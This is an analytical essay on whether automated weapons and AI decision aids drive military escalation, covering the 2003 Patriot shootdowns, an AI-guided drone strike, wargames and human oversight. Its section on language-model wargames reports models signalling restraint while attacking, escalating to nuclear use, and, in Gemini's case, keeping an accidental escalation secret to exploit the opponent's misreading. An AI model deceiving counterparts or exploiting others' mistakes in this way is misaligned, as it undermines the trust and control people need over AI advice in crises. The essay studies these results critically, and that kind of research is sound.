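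Each system's actions could trigger a response from the other. The F-16's warning equipment detected the Patriot's radar beam, and the F-16 responded with a missile of the kind that Patriot crews were permitted to shoot down in self-defence. The exchange could therefore have continued, but the missile disabled the radar and ended it after a single reply, which had already escalated the encounter from a radar beam to an explosion.

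A person decided to fire, so the incident was not an exchange between two fully automatic systems. It is less clear how much control people had over the battery. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the equipment on automatic. Riggs, who was there, recalled that everyone thought they were under mortar attack when the American missile hit. The reported mortar fire may have been the missile exploding, and StrategyPage's claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

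Other pilots had responded less violently when a Patriot locked onto their aircraft. Some released decoys, turned hard and called controllers in radar planes to have the battery break its lock, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Rival patrols may have nobody to call in the same way. The F-16 pilot also encountered the radar a day after the Tornado's loss, when a lock from any source must have seemed more dangerous, so an earlier accident can make the next response stronger without any change in software.

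In a similar episode between real adversaries, American F-16 pilots patrolling southern Iraq in November 1996 fired at suspected Iraqi missile sites in two separate incidents after cockpit warnings. Later analysis of the first incident did not support the initial indication of radar activity, according to DVIDS's *Warning Gear Triggers Missile Strikes*, so the pilot may have fired in response to a signal that no Iraqi radar had sent. The US defence secretary, William Perry, kept the rules of engagement unchanged while the investigation continued.

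### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board's task force gave the F-16 incident one sentence in its public summary, which said that the pilot had attacked what the pilot took to be an enemy missile system. Its wider findings covered all three cases. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Patriot, airborne radar and naval systems did not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". The automatic procedures and the training to trust them were poorly suited to the campaign. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

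The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could already have held its fire, so more control would not have been enough to prevent the shootdown. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew becomes fully automated in practice. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his report, attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mixture of human and machine failures.

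Ding (2024) argues that earlier choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk, and that software development kept users and programmers too far apart. He also examines the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis system that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computers had recorded the airliner as climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. The crew had misread correct data, unlike the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, which believed a wrong label on its screen. Giving people more authority helps when the label is wrong only if they have grounds to doubt it, and may not help when they misread correct data.

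Friendly fire has continued, but it is weak evidence about automation by itself, because crews also misidentify aircraft when no automation is involved. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. Janes reports that the Navy found many causes of that shootdown and three other incidents on the same deployment. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* links another shootdown to the dangers of automated weapons, but a retired serviceman who had served in Kuwait told the magazine he was puzzled by how it could have happened.

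### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that AI had guided the drone without a human operator. The newspaper's sources were Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and investigators who had examined wreckage.

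According to Meduza's summary of their explanation, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular site. As the drone approaches, its software selects the final target, such as a propane tank, from the kinds of object it has learned to recognise. With no radio link, nobody could call the drone off if a bus pulled in beside the tank.

The investigators found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six drones gave off no radio signals. This is good evidence against remote control but poor evidence that the drones chose their targets. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an account of the investigation in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a machine without an antenna could simply follow a programmed route.

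The claim about target selection depends mainly on the drones' computers. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the newspaper's photograph was its product. Ukrainian experts said one module was unencrypted and contained terrain images for navigation, along with code that showed which objects the drone was trained to attack. If they read the code correctly, this is strong evidence, but it comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article.

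The claim that this was the first such case needs qualification. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) presents it in its headline as documented fact. Rzeczpospolita reports the more careful view of Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies that, if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of AI killing civilians. Her description does not cover soldiers, other armies or deaths that nobody investigated. A UN panel of experts had already written in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it called lethal autonomous weapons, had been used against retreating forces in Libya in 2020. The panel did not establish that any of these drones had killed anybody while choosing its own target.

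Casualty statistics don't show how common such strikes are. The UN's monitoring mission verified at least 437 civilian deaths in Ukraine in July 2026, and short-range drones near the front caused 111 of them, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN mission reports highest monthly number of civilian deaths and injuries* (2026). Those figures sort deaths by type of weapon and don't record whether an operator or a program chose the target.

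Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, with no reported deaths so far. Both armies may soon have many such weapons, but a drone that attacks a petrol station isn't interacting with another automated weapon that could detect it and fire back.

### Software that recommends targets

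Commanders using decision-support systems decide how much time their staff spend on each proposed target, because no approaching missile limits the time available. When the list of targets is longer, staff usually spend less time on each one.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that image-recognition software had helped to find targets for air strikes in the Middle East that month. She said a person checked the result of every step involving AI. Central Command had also tried software that suggested attack plans and weapons, and found that its suggestions were frequently worse than people's.

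Critics say human checks can quickly become a formality. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. An intelligence officer, speaking anonymously, told Abraham that he spent about twenty seconds on each target. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officer's account is accurate, he spent about a third of the time available to the crew that shot down the Tornado, even though he faced no incoming attack.

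Faster targeting could still escalate a conflict, because a rival may interpret a sudden rise in strikes as a change in intentions. But that escalation would take hours or days, and people on both sides would formally approve each step.

### Two hostile systems

None of these incidents involved two hostile autonomous systems escalating against each other. The F-16 and the Patriot reacted to each other but belonged to the same coalition, and a pilot decided to fire. The pilots in 1996 faced a real adversary, but one of the signals may have been false, and there is no sign of an automatic Iraqi response. In Zaporizhzhia, probably only one side used an autonomous system.

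Phalanx and Patriot have been in service for many years, but this offers less reassurance than it seems to, because they mostly wait for missiles. A flash war would need armed systems on both sides that meet often and respond to each other, and few forces have yet put such systems within range of each other. Poor records also make a brief exchange easy to miss. Riggs reported that none of the electronic data recorders in Lieutenant White's case was working, which made the events nearly impossible to reconstruct, even for an army investigating its own battery. Leys mentions a proposal to fit autonomous weapons with a "black box" that would explain their actions, but notes that the explanation has limited value if a malfunction has already led to fighting.

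The 2003 incidents therefore support the first steps of the escalation argument, in which a false label or an ambiguous signal leads to a lethal response. Researchers still have to rely on wargames and simulations to study what rival systems would do over the next twenty rounds.

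## What have wargames and AI simulations shown?

In a wargame, players act as rival governments or commanders in an invented crisis, and organisers decide the result of each move. Organisers can give players weapons that no army has fielded yet, so a wargame can put two highly automated forces in the same crisis well before this happens in reality.

### RAND's game in East Asia

Yuna Wong led one of the first such studies at RAND and described it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In her scenario, China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. Her team asked whether making decisions at machine speed would also cause conflicts to escalate at machine speed.

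The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published an account of the moves in December 2020. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system advising Chinese commanders, but the attack had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. Players used such settings to signal resolve, according to RAND's summary of the study. China only watched the exercises.

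China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and the allies sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. Those were the first deaths, and Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that." China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. As the game ended, the United States said it would have considered attacking China's carriers.

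RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the published moves only partly support this. None of them is a series of automatic replies within seconds, and the one system that the account describes as fully autonomous, the missile defences during the exercises, provoked no reply. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation account, two other causes matter more: the Americans did not understand what the AI-directed blockade was for, and China may have thought it could sink an empty ship at little risk. Both are forms of inadvertent escalation, but neither requires machine-speed decisions.

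RAND's analysts also judged escalation less likely, and mistakes less serious, when people make the decisions and machines take the losses. They considered the opposite arrangement, with machines deciding and crews aboard the ships, the most dangerous. The allies were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the dangerous one. But the allies' caution also let China choose when the conflict would escalate, so a government studying this game could decide to copy China's approach.

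These findings all come from one game, in a study that RAND called exploratory. The weapons were imaginary, so people had to decide how the weapons would behave, and a different group might have stopped at the blockade.

### Does it matter what players know about a rival's AI?

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports on two tabletop exercises in early 2023 that were intended to be closer to an experiment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played Green, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups, whose briefings differed on only one point. One group received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, and the other was told that this was unknown.

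The crisis had three rounds. In the first, players chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and airfields with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

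Most of the comparisons showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. In the first round, they chose a similar mix of responses with similar average severity, and they later gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. They also didn't differ significantly in which part of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, though their reasons differed. Players who knew about Purple's AI talked about disrupting its decision systems to slow the crisis down. Those who didn't know about it preferred to destroy weapons, and some worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from old data and giving worse advice.

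The exception came in the third round, when the group that did not know about Purple's AI chose a stronger conventional response. Its players argued for escalating now to end the crisis sooner. The result is plausible, but it is one significant difference among six reported comparisons. Even if the briefing had made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. The null results are also weak evidence, because 29 players are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

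CSIS presents its findings as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the design cannot support that conclusion because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS lists a "no AI" group among the improvements for future games. More importantly for machine-speed escalation, the organisers had scripted Purple's moves, so Purple escalated whatever Green did. The exercise could measure how Green responded to Purple, but no loop could form between them, so there was no round gain to measure.

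In the discussions, the players argued that warning software trained on past data would seldom predict a war because wars are rare, and would probably classify extra surveillance flights as routine. That holds only if engineers let the software follow the historical frequencies. Engineers who fear a missed attack more than a false alarm will set it to warn more readily, as the Patriot's broad criteria in 2003 showed.

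### Language models take the players' seats

Researchers began using language models as wargame players because human experts are expensive and can't play the same crisis a hundred times without remembering it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies. In the first, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had several models choose from a fixed list of moves in simplified conflicts, and found that several of them tended to escalate. The second, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), ran a crisis between the United States and China with human experts and, separately, with language models. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, that their choices shifted with the framing of the scenario, and that they responded little to differences between opponents.

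Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, wanted longer games in which reputations could form. He used three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army.

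In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then produced a public signal and an action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint while attacking. Both sides moved at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched their signals about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini's did half the time. When Claude's actions reached the higher levels, they were usually harsher than its signals.

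The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. After each turn, the side that chose the harsher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values. A lead of five points won the game outright.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Each model appears 14 times, because a game against itself counts twice.

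| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical nuclear use (450+) | Strategic nuclear threat (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Accounts of Payne's study usually say that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games. Payne does report that figure, but he also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games. Panda and Reddie (2026) say in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that at least one side engaged in signalling in 95% of the games, but Payne reports that this happened in every game.

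Payne's two figures can both be right, since 20 games out of 21 is 95%. In one game GPT-5.2 played itself for forty turns and neither side went beyond signalling, so that game is probably the exception in both counts. But the label "tactical use" is too simple, because it covers every action valued at 450 or more, including two threats that the appendix lists at 850 and 950. A side can threaten to destroy cities without firing a weapon, and the appendix mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anybody had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those were three separate games in which no weapon was used later, 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, would still have included a nuclear strike, so the main finding holds.

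### Deadlines and concessions

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2's play differed most between the two conditions. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, and its median peak escalation level was 175, at which a side moves tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak was 900. Opponents had learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2 and were often unprepared when it struck near the end. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline and two of six with one.

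Time pressure is only part of the difference, because the deadline games also used different scenarios. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. In one deadline scenario, both leaders were told in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that they faced the destruction of their regime and had to consider all options. All three cases of a side reaching all-out nuclear war occurred in those two scenarios.

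Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action they took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9% of all choices. Nuclear pressure seldom worked, with opponents lowering their own level of escalation after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves.

Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that his rules gave territory to whichever side acted more harshly. A side that made a concession would normally lose ground, and the models could see the result of each turn before choosing again. In several scenarios, they were also told that backing down would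 drive away allies or invite new challenges. Real leaders face such risks too, and some have still backed down, as Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962. But a territory score leaves out reasons he had to fear nuclear war, and a side in Payne's game could launch an all-out attack and win.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the game had a 5, 10 or 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps harsher. The chance depended on how high the risk of miscalculation was judged to be. The side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental, but its opponent saw only the harsher action.

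This happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, and accounts for both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war. Once, it had chosen a final nuclear warning (950), and the rule raised that by one step. The other time, it had chosen several tactical strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the rule raised that by three. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 never chose it, so its 14% in the table measures only where its games ended up.

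No model told its opponent that an action had been unintended, although the instructions prompted them to consider it. Some reasoned that staying silent gave them an advantage. After one accident, Gemini wrote in its private reasoning that its opponent now overestimated its recklessness, and that it could use this to hold its gains.

The opponents read the accidents as deliberate. After Claude escalated by accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude showed "a consistent escalation bias" and sent unreliable signals. Gemini, also facing Claude, treated an accident as part of a pattern of broken promises. Payne compares this to a well-known human error, in which people attribute others' actions to their character and overlook their circumstances.

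He gives examples but doesn't count how often an opponent considered that a move might be an accident. The game also pushed the models towards the hostile reading. Each player had a record of the other's recent moves, which marked a large jump as an escalation beyond the stated signal. The worst ones stayed on a separate list headed "significant past deceptions". A human player given that list might well have drawn the same conclusion.

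The accident rule still reflects a problem that the northern and southern navies would face. The side with the faulty boat knows more than its rival, has a reason to stay silent, and may not be believed if it speaks. A later RAND exercise on an AI attack of unknown origin examined a related problem, in which a government does not know whom to ask.

### Where does the escalation come from?

Three explanations are in play, and they have different consequences for anyone who wants to use these models.

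Panda and Reddie blame the training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear crisis or tolerate a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings whose records never reach a training set. A model trained on this material would be expected to produce hawkish reasoning. They think the results are good evidence about language models but very weak evidence about how people would behave in a crisis.

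Payne thinks GPT-5.2 acquired a preference for restraint late in training, when developers adjust a model using human ratings of its answers. He thinks a deadline could overcome this preference, but admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove his explanation.

League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the games themselves cause the escalation. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let them set their own aims and write their own moves. The players avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players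 used nuclear weapons.

The contrast is striking, but the sample is tiny. League and Dawson describe their study in one place as three cases with a few runs each and in another as a three-run study. They also note at least two differences from Payne's set-up, in which the models chose moves from a menu and were given a goal. But players wrote their own moves in all three of League and Dawson's versions, so a menu can't explain why the third went differently from the second. The new goal is the obvious candidate, and chance is the main alternative.

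Payne's scoring rules make the League and Dawson explanation more likely, because awarding territory for harsher action gives players a goal, whatever the prompt says. But the rules cannot fully explain the results, because different models behaved very differently under the same ones. In Payne's scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. Against GPT-5.2, Claude went as far as 575, a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 250 or below. GPT-5.2 against itself never passed 125 in forty turns. Each of these results comes from a single game, so some of the differences may be luck. The differences also count against the training-data explanation, at least in its simplest form, since all three models presumably learned from much the same strategic classics.

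League and Dawson propose a direct test that would use one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and vary only whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. They estimate that it would take a few hundred runs. Repetition alone won't settle the matter, because running a biased model more times only measures the bias more precisely. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the game, which suggests that a model sometimes recites history when it appears to be making a decision.

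### Can prompts and settings reduce it?

If the goal explains much of the escalation, a military staff could easily reduce it by changing what it asks for. The same model might give very different advice when asked how to end the dispute than when asked how to win it. League and Dawson want to compare prompts, model versions and developers to find and reduce unwanted tendencies. Payne leaves for future work the question of whether prompting or further training can change the preferences he observed. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about restraint and ending wars, partly because models will read it.

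GPT-5.2 would have looked cautious to anyone who tested it only in the open-ended games, so a model's behavior under one set of conditions is not a reliable guide to its behavior under others. Payne therefore recommends testing models with and without time pressure. The language of a prompt may also matter. League and Dawson cite research in Nature which found that models give answers more favorable to a government that controls its country's press when prompted in that country's language. The study was not about war, but a staff working in Mandarin may get different advice from the same model than a staff working in English.

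In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 showed the restraint a safety engineer would want, but it lost every game to a rival model. A defence ministry that ran similar trials to choose a system would see a cautious model losing, and might remove the caution. Whether that would be the right decision depends on whether a real crisis rewards harshness as Payne's scoring does, and no simulation can establish that.

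### From turns to seconds

None of the language-model games were timed. A 15-turn deadline limits the number of moves, but a turn could stand for a minute or a week. The three models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns, or some 1,200 words per side per turn. A patrol boat that follows a fixed rule produces no written reasoning before it locks its radar, and the program that classifies its radar signals was not trained on books about deterrence. If the models' hawkishness comes from such books, or from a prompt about national humiliation, there is no reason to expect it in the boat, whose behaviour depends on the thresholds its engineers chose.

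The games also leave out misidentification, which caused most of the damage in 2003, when Patriot crews acted on a wrong label. Payne's players always received a correct description of what the other side had done. Accidents in his game changed a player's action, but the opponent was still told correctly what that action was. The opponent could therefore misjudge why a nuclear strike had happened, but could not mistake an airliner for a nuclear strike.

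One result does carry over to the boats, though more as an illustration than as evidence. In the scenario about allies, GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling when it played itself, but when it played Claude, Claude used nuclear weapons. A tester who had seen only the first game would have learned little about the second. Similarly, the southern navy can learn little about an encounter with the northern boats by testing only its own update. To study the boats directly, researchers would need both navies' secret control software, running in real time with realistic sensor noise. Without the rival's software, a navy could test its own against many guesses about the rival's to see which lead to gunfire.

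The language-model results apply most directly to decision support, where an officer asks a model for options and has minutes or hours to consider them. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models decide on nuclear use, but he expects them to play a growing part in choosing targets and assessing escalation. His games included no officer who could reject the models' advice. The human players at RAND and CSIS could refuse any option, but they had time to discuss it, which an officer with twenty seconds to decide would not have.

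## Can human supervisors stop an escalation in time?

In the encounter between the two patrols, the southern duty officer has twenty seconds after the first radar lock to complete the five steps needed to prevent the warning burst. The times here are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The officer picks out the alert from everything else on the screen | 4 |
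| Understand | The officer works out whether the lock is a fault, a bluff or the start of an attack | 25 |
| Decide | The officer chooses whether to stop the burst | 8 |
| Transmit | The order reaches the boat and the boat accepts it | 3 |
| Take effect | The gun stops | 2 |

The order takes a total of 42 seconds to arrive, and the boat fires long before then. A better radio would save three seconds at most. The officer could meet the deadline by skipping the second step, which would cut the total to 17 seconds. But an officer who presses the button at every alert without knowing what it means is no more useful than a rule against firing. The navy could instead lengthen the delay to sixty seconds and accept that it might lose a boat when a lock really was the start of an attack.

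More information doesn't always make the second step faster. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third reads the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label gets lost, so an officer sees three consistent reports of a strike that never happened. The officer would need time to discover that all three had the same origin.

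### When the officer is late or silent

An officer in the loop has to approve the shot, while an officer on the loop can only veto it. Both arrangements give the same result if the officer answers correctly and in time, but opposite results if the officer answers too late, after 42 seconds, or has left the room. If the shot needs approval, the boat does not fire, which is harmless if the lock was a fault, but the navy may lose the boat if the attack was real. If the officer can only veto the shot, the boat fires, which may save it from a real attack but also means it fires because of a fault when there is no attack.

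Letting a weapon fire unless a human vetoes it makes sense for a gun such as Phalanx, which has only seconds to save a crew. The case is much weaker for an uncrewed boat on a peacetime patrol, where most radar locks are not attacks and losing the boat would cost only money.

If a boat needs an officer's approval to fire, a rival can stop it from firing by jamming its radio link, so a navy that expects jamming has a reason to prefer giving the officer a veto instead. But jamming would then remove the officer's only means of stopping the boat, at a time when its software is likely to be registering a hostile act.

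Officers may also worry about blame. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research which found that people condemn harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. If that holds in a command post, an officer who is unsure will tend to do nothing, which prevents a shot if the system needs approval to fire but allows it if the system fires unless vetoed.

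### Stopping only one side

Even if the southern officer stops the boat in time, the northern boat detects only that the southern boat has gone quiet, which could mean restraint, damage or preparation for something worse.

Whether one navy can end the exchange alone depends on the northern boat's rules. In the original encounter, the northern boat holds its lock only as long as the southern boat does, so either navy can end the exchange. If each officer has an even chance of acting in time, and the chances are independent, at least one will succeed in three encounters out of four. But if the northern software keeps firing until it no longer detects a threat, or has already called in other patrols, both officers must succeed, which will happen in only one encounter out of four. Once a missile is in flight, it may be impossible to control.

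Neither officer knows which situation applies, because the rival's rules are secret. Each therefore has a reason to let the other stop first.

### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Requiring an officer's approval does little good if the officer approves whatever the screen recommends. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The usual explanation for uncritical approval is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have raised doubt. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

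Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had to classify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly made some recommendations right and others wrong. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

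The researchers counted automation bias when a participant switched to an algorithm's wrong answer, using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets made this error in 20 of 516 trials with AI advice (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals include trials where the advice was right, which made the error impossible. For wrong advice alone, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill at the task, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

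The researchers think training may explain the difference but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were volunteers, and AI changed rapidly in the three years between the two surveys. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

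Cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The number of trials is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people whose first answer already matched correct advice and who therefore had nothing to change. The researchers say they can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

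Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but that would require the "tested" advisers to give better advice, and in the experiment they were wrong as often as the others. The cadets had no way of knowing this. The Patriot crews of 2003, whose training had taught them to trust their system, also had no way of knowing that their trust was misplaced.

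In one study, serving military personnel were more inclined to distrust a targeting system's recommendations than to defer to them. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system. The experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion.

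In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than a decision-support system. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations, but argues that legal scholars have treated automation bias as a fact without testing it.

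Work by the Australian Army Research Centre gives him some support. It put participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, instead of relying on surveys alone, and found that people may disregard an AI tool's data entirely. That could prevent a bad strike, but it could also lead an officer to ignore a correct message that an approaching aircraft is harmless.

The evidence from actual operations is disputed. The twenty-second checks reported for Israel's Lavender program are often cited as an example of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, better training for individual officers would have changed little, because even a properly sceptical officer can have orders to approve anything above a certain score.

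### From one decision to thirty

The West Point cadets had no more than ten seconds, but they dealt with one aircraft at a time, nobody was shooting at them, and in the easier rounds the picture contained the answer. The southern officer has to judge a rival's intentions, which a recognition chart can't show.

The Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve a strike, and refusing a planned strike usually does little immediate harm. The same person might be much less wary of the machine's advice during an apparent attack, when not responding may mean losing a boat or a crew.

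Most of the advice an officer receives during an exchange is correct. In the jamming incident, only the first alert was mistaken. A perfectly calibrated officer who missed that error could approve a reply to every later alert and still escalate the incident. Experiments on automation bias measure whether people spot false statements, but this officer needs to doubt a true one, or at least ask what started the exchange.

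Several alerts at once make a mistaken approval more likely. If an officer followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time, and each decision was independent, the officer would approve at least one of ten wrong recommendations 58% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because an officer who recognises one fault may recognise it when it recurs. It could also be much higher if the officer is tired or has less time for each alert.

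Armed forces already use AI to make more decisions with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting system, performed about as well as a cell with more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq war. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, AI helped its forces to hit 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Georgia Tech (2026). Staff may have had longer than that to consider each target, because they can work in parallel and had presumably prepared many targets beforehand. In a theoretical argument, Shereshevsky worries that even lawful strikes will become more destructive when software can propose them faster than an army could previously carry them out.

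### How automation could buy time

The opposing view is that if people have too little time to act, machines could give them more by detecting threats earlier or preparing options faster.

In the Phalanx example, the ship had some ninety seconds' warning of a low-flying missile. A radar drone circling 500 metres up could detect the missile at roughly 90 kilometres, provided its launcher was at least that far away, which would give the crew five minutes. But the drone would also cover about ten times as much sea as the ship's own radar, with perhaps ten times as many harmless contacts, so the crew would spend some of the extra time sorting them.

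Software can shorten preparation too. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced plans in under a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes. Reviewers rated 97% of the AI system's plans viable, compared with 48% of the human planners'. However, the vendor had cleaned up the data first, and one operator called the result an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. A commander could use the time saved to consider whether to act at all, but one who fears that the other side has the same software may act sooner instead.

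AI advice might slow a crisis down if decision-makers stop to question it. At a workshop on a Taiwan crisis, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) offered experts a hypothetical AI assistant that would propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked so that they could interpret its recommendations. But they had time to ask in a workshop discussion, and staff who had used the assistant every day for a year might ask fewer questions.

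Automation can also make it safer to wait. A navy that loses an uncrewed boat has no dead sailors to avenge, and if its other forces can survive a first attack, it can require approval for every shot. RAND's analysts came to a similar view. But uncrewed targets also make attack more tempting. In RAND's wargame, China may have sunk an uncrewed cargo ship because the risk seemed small.

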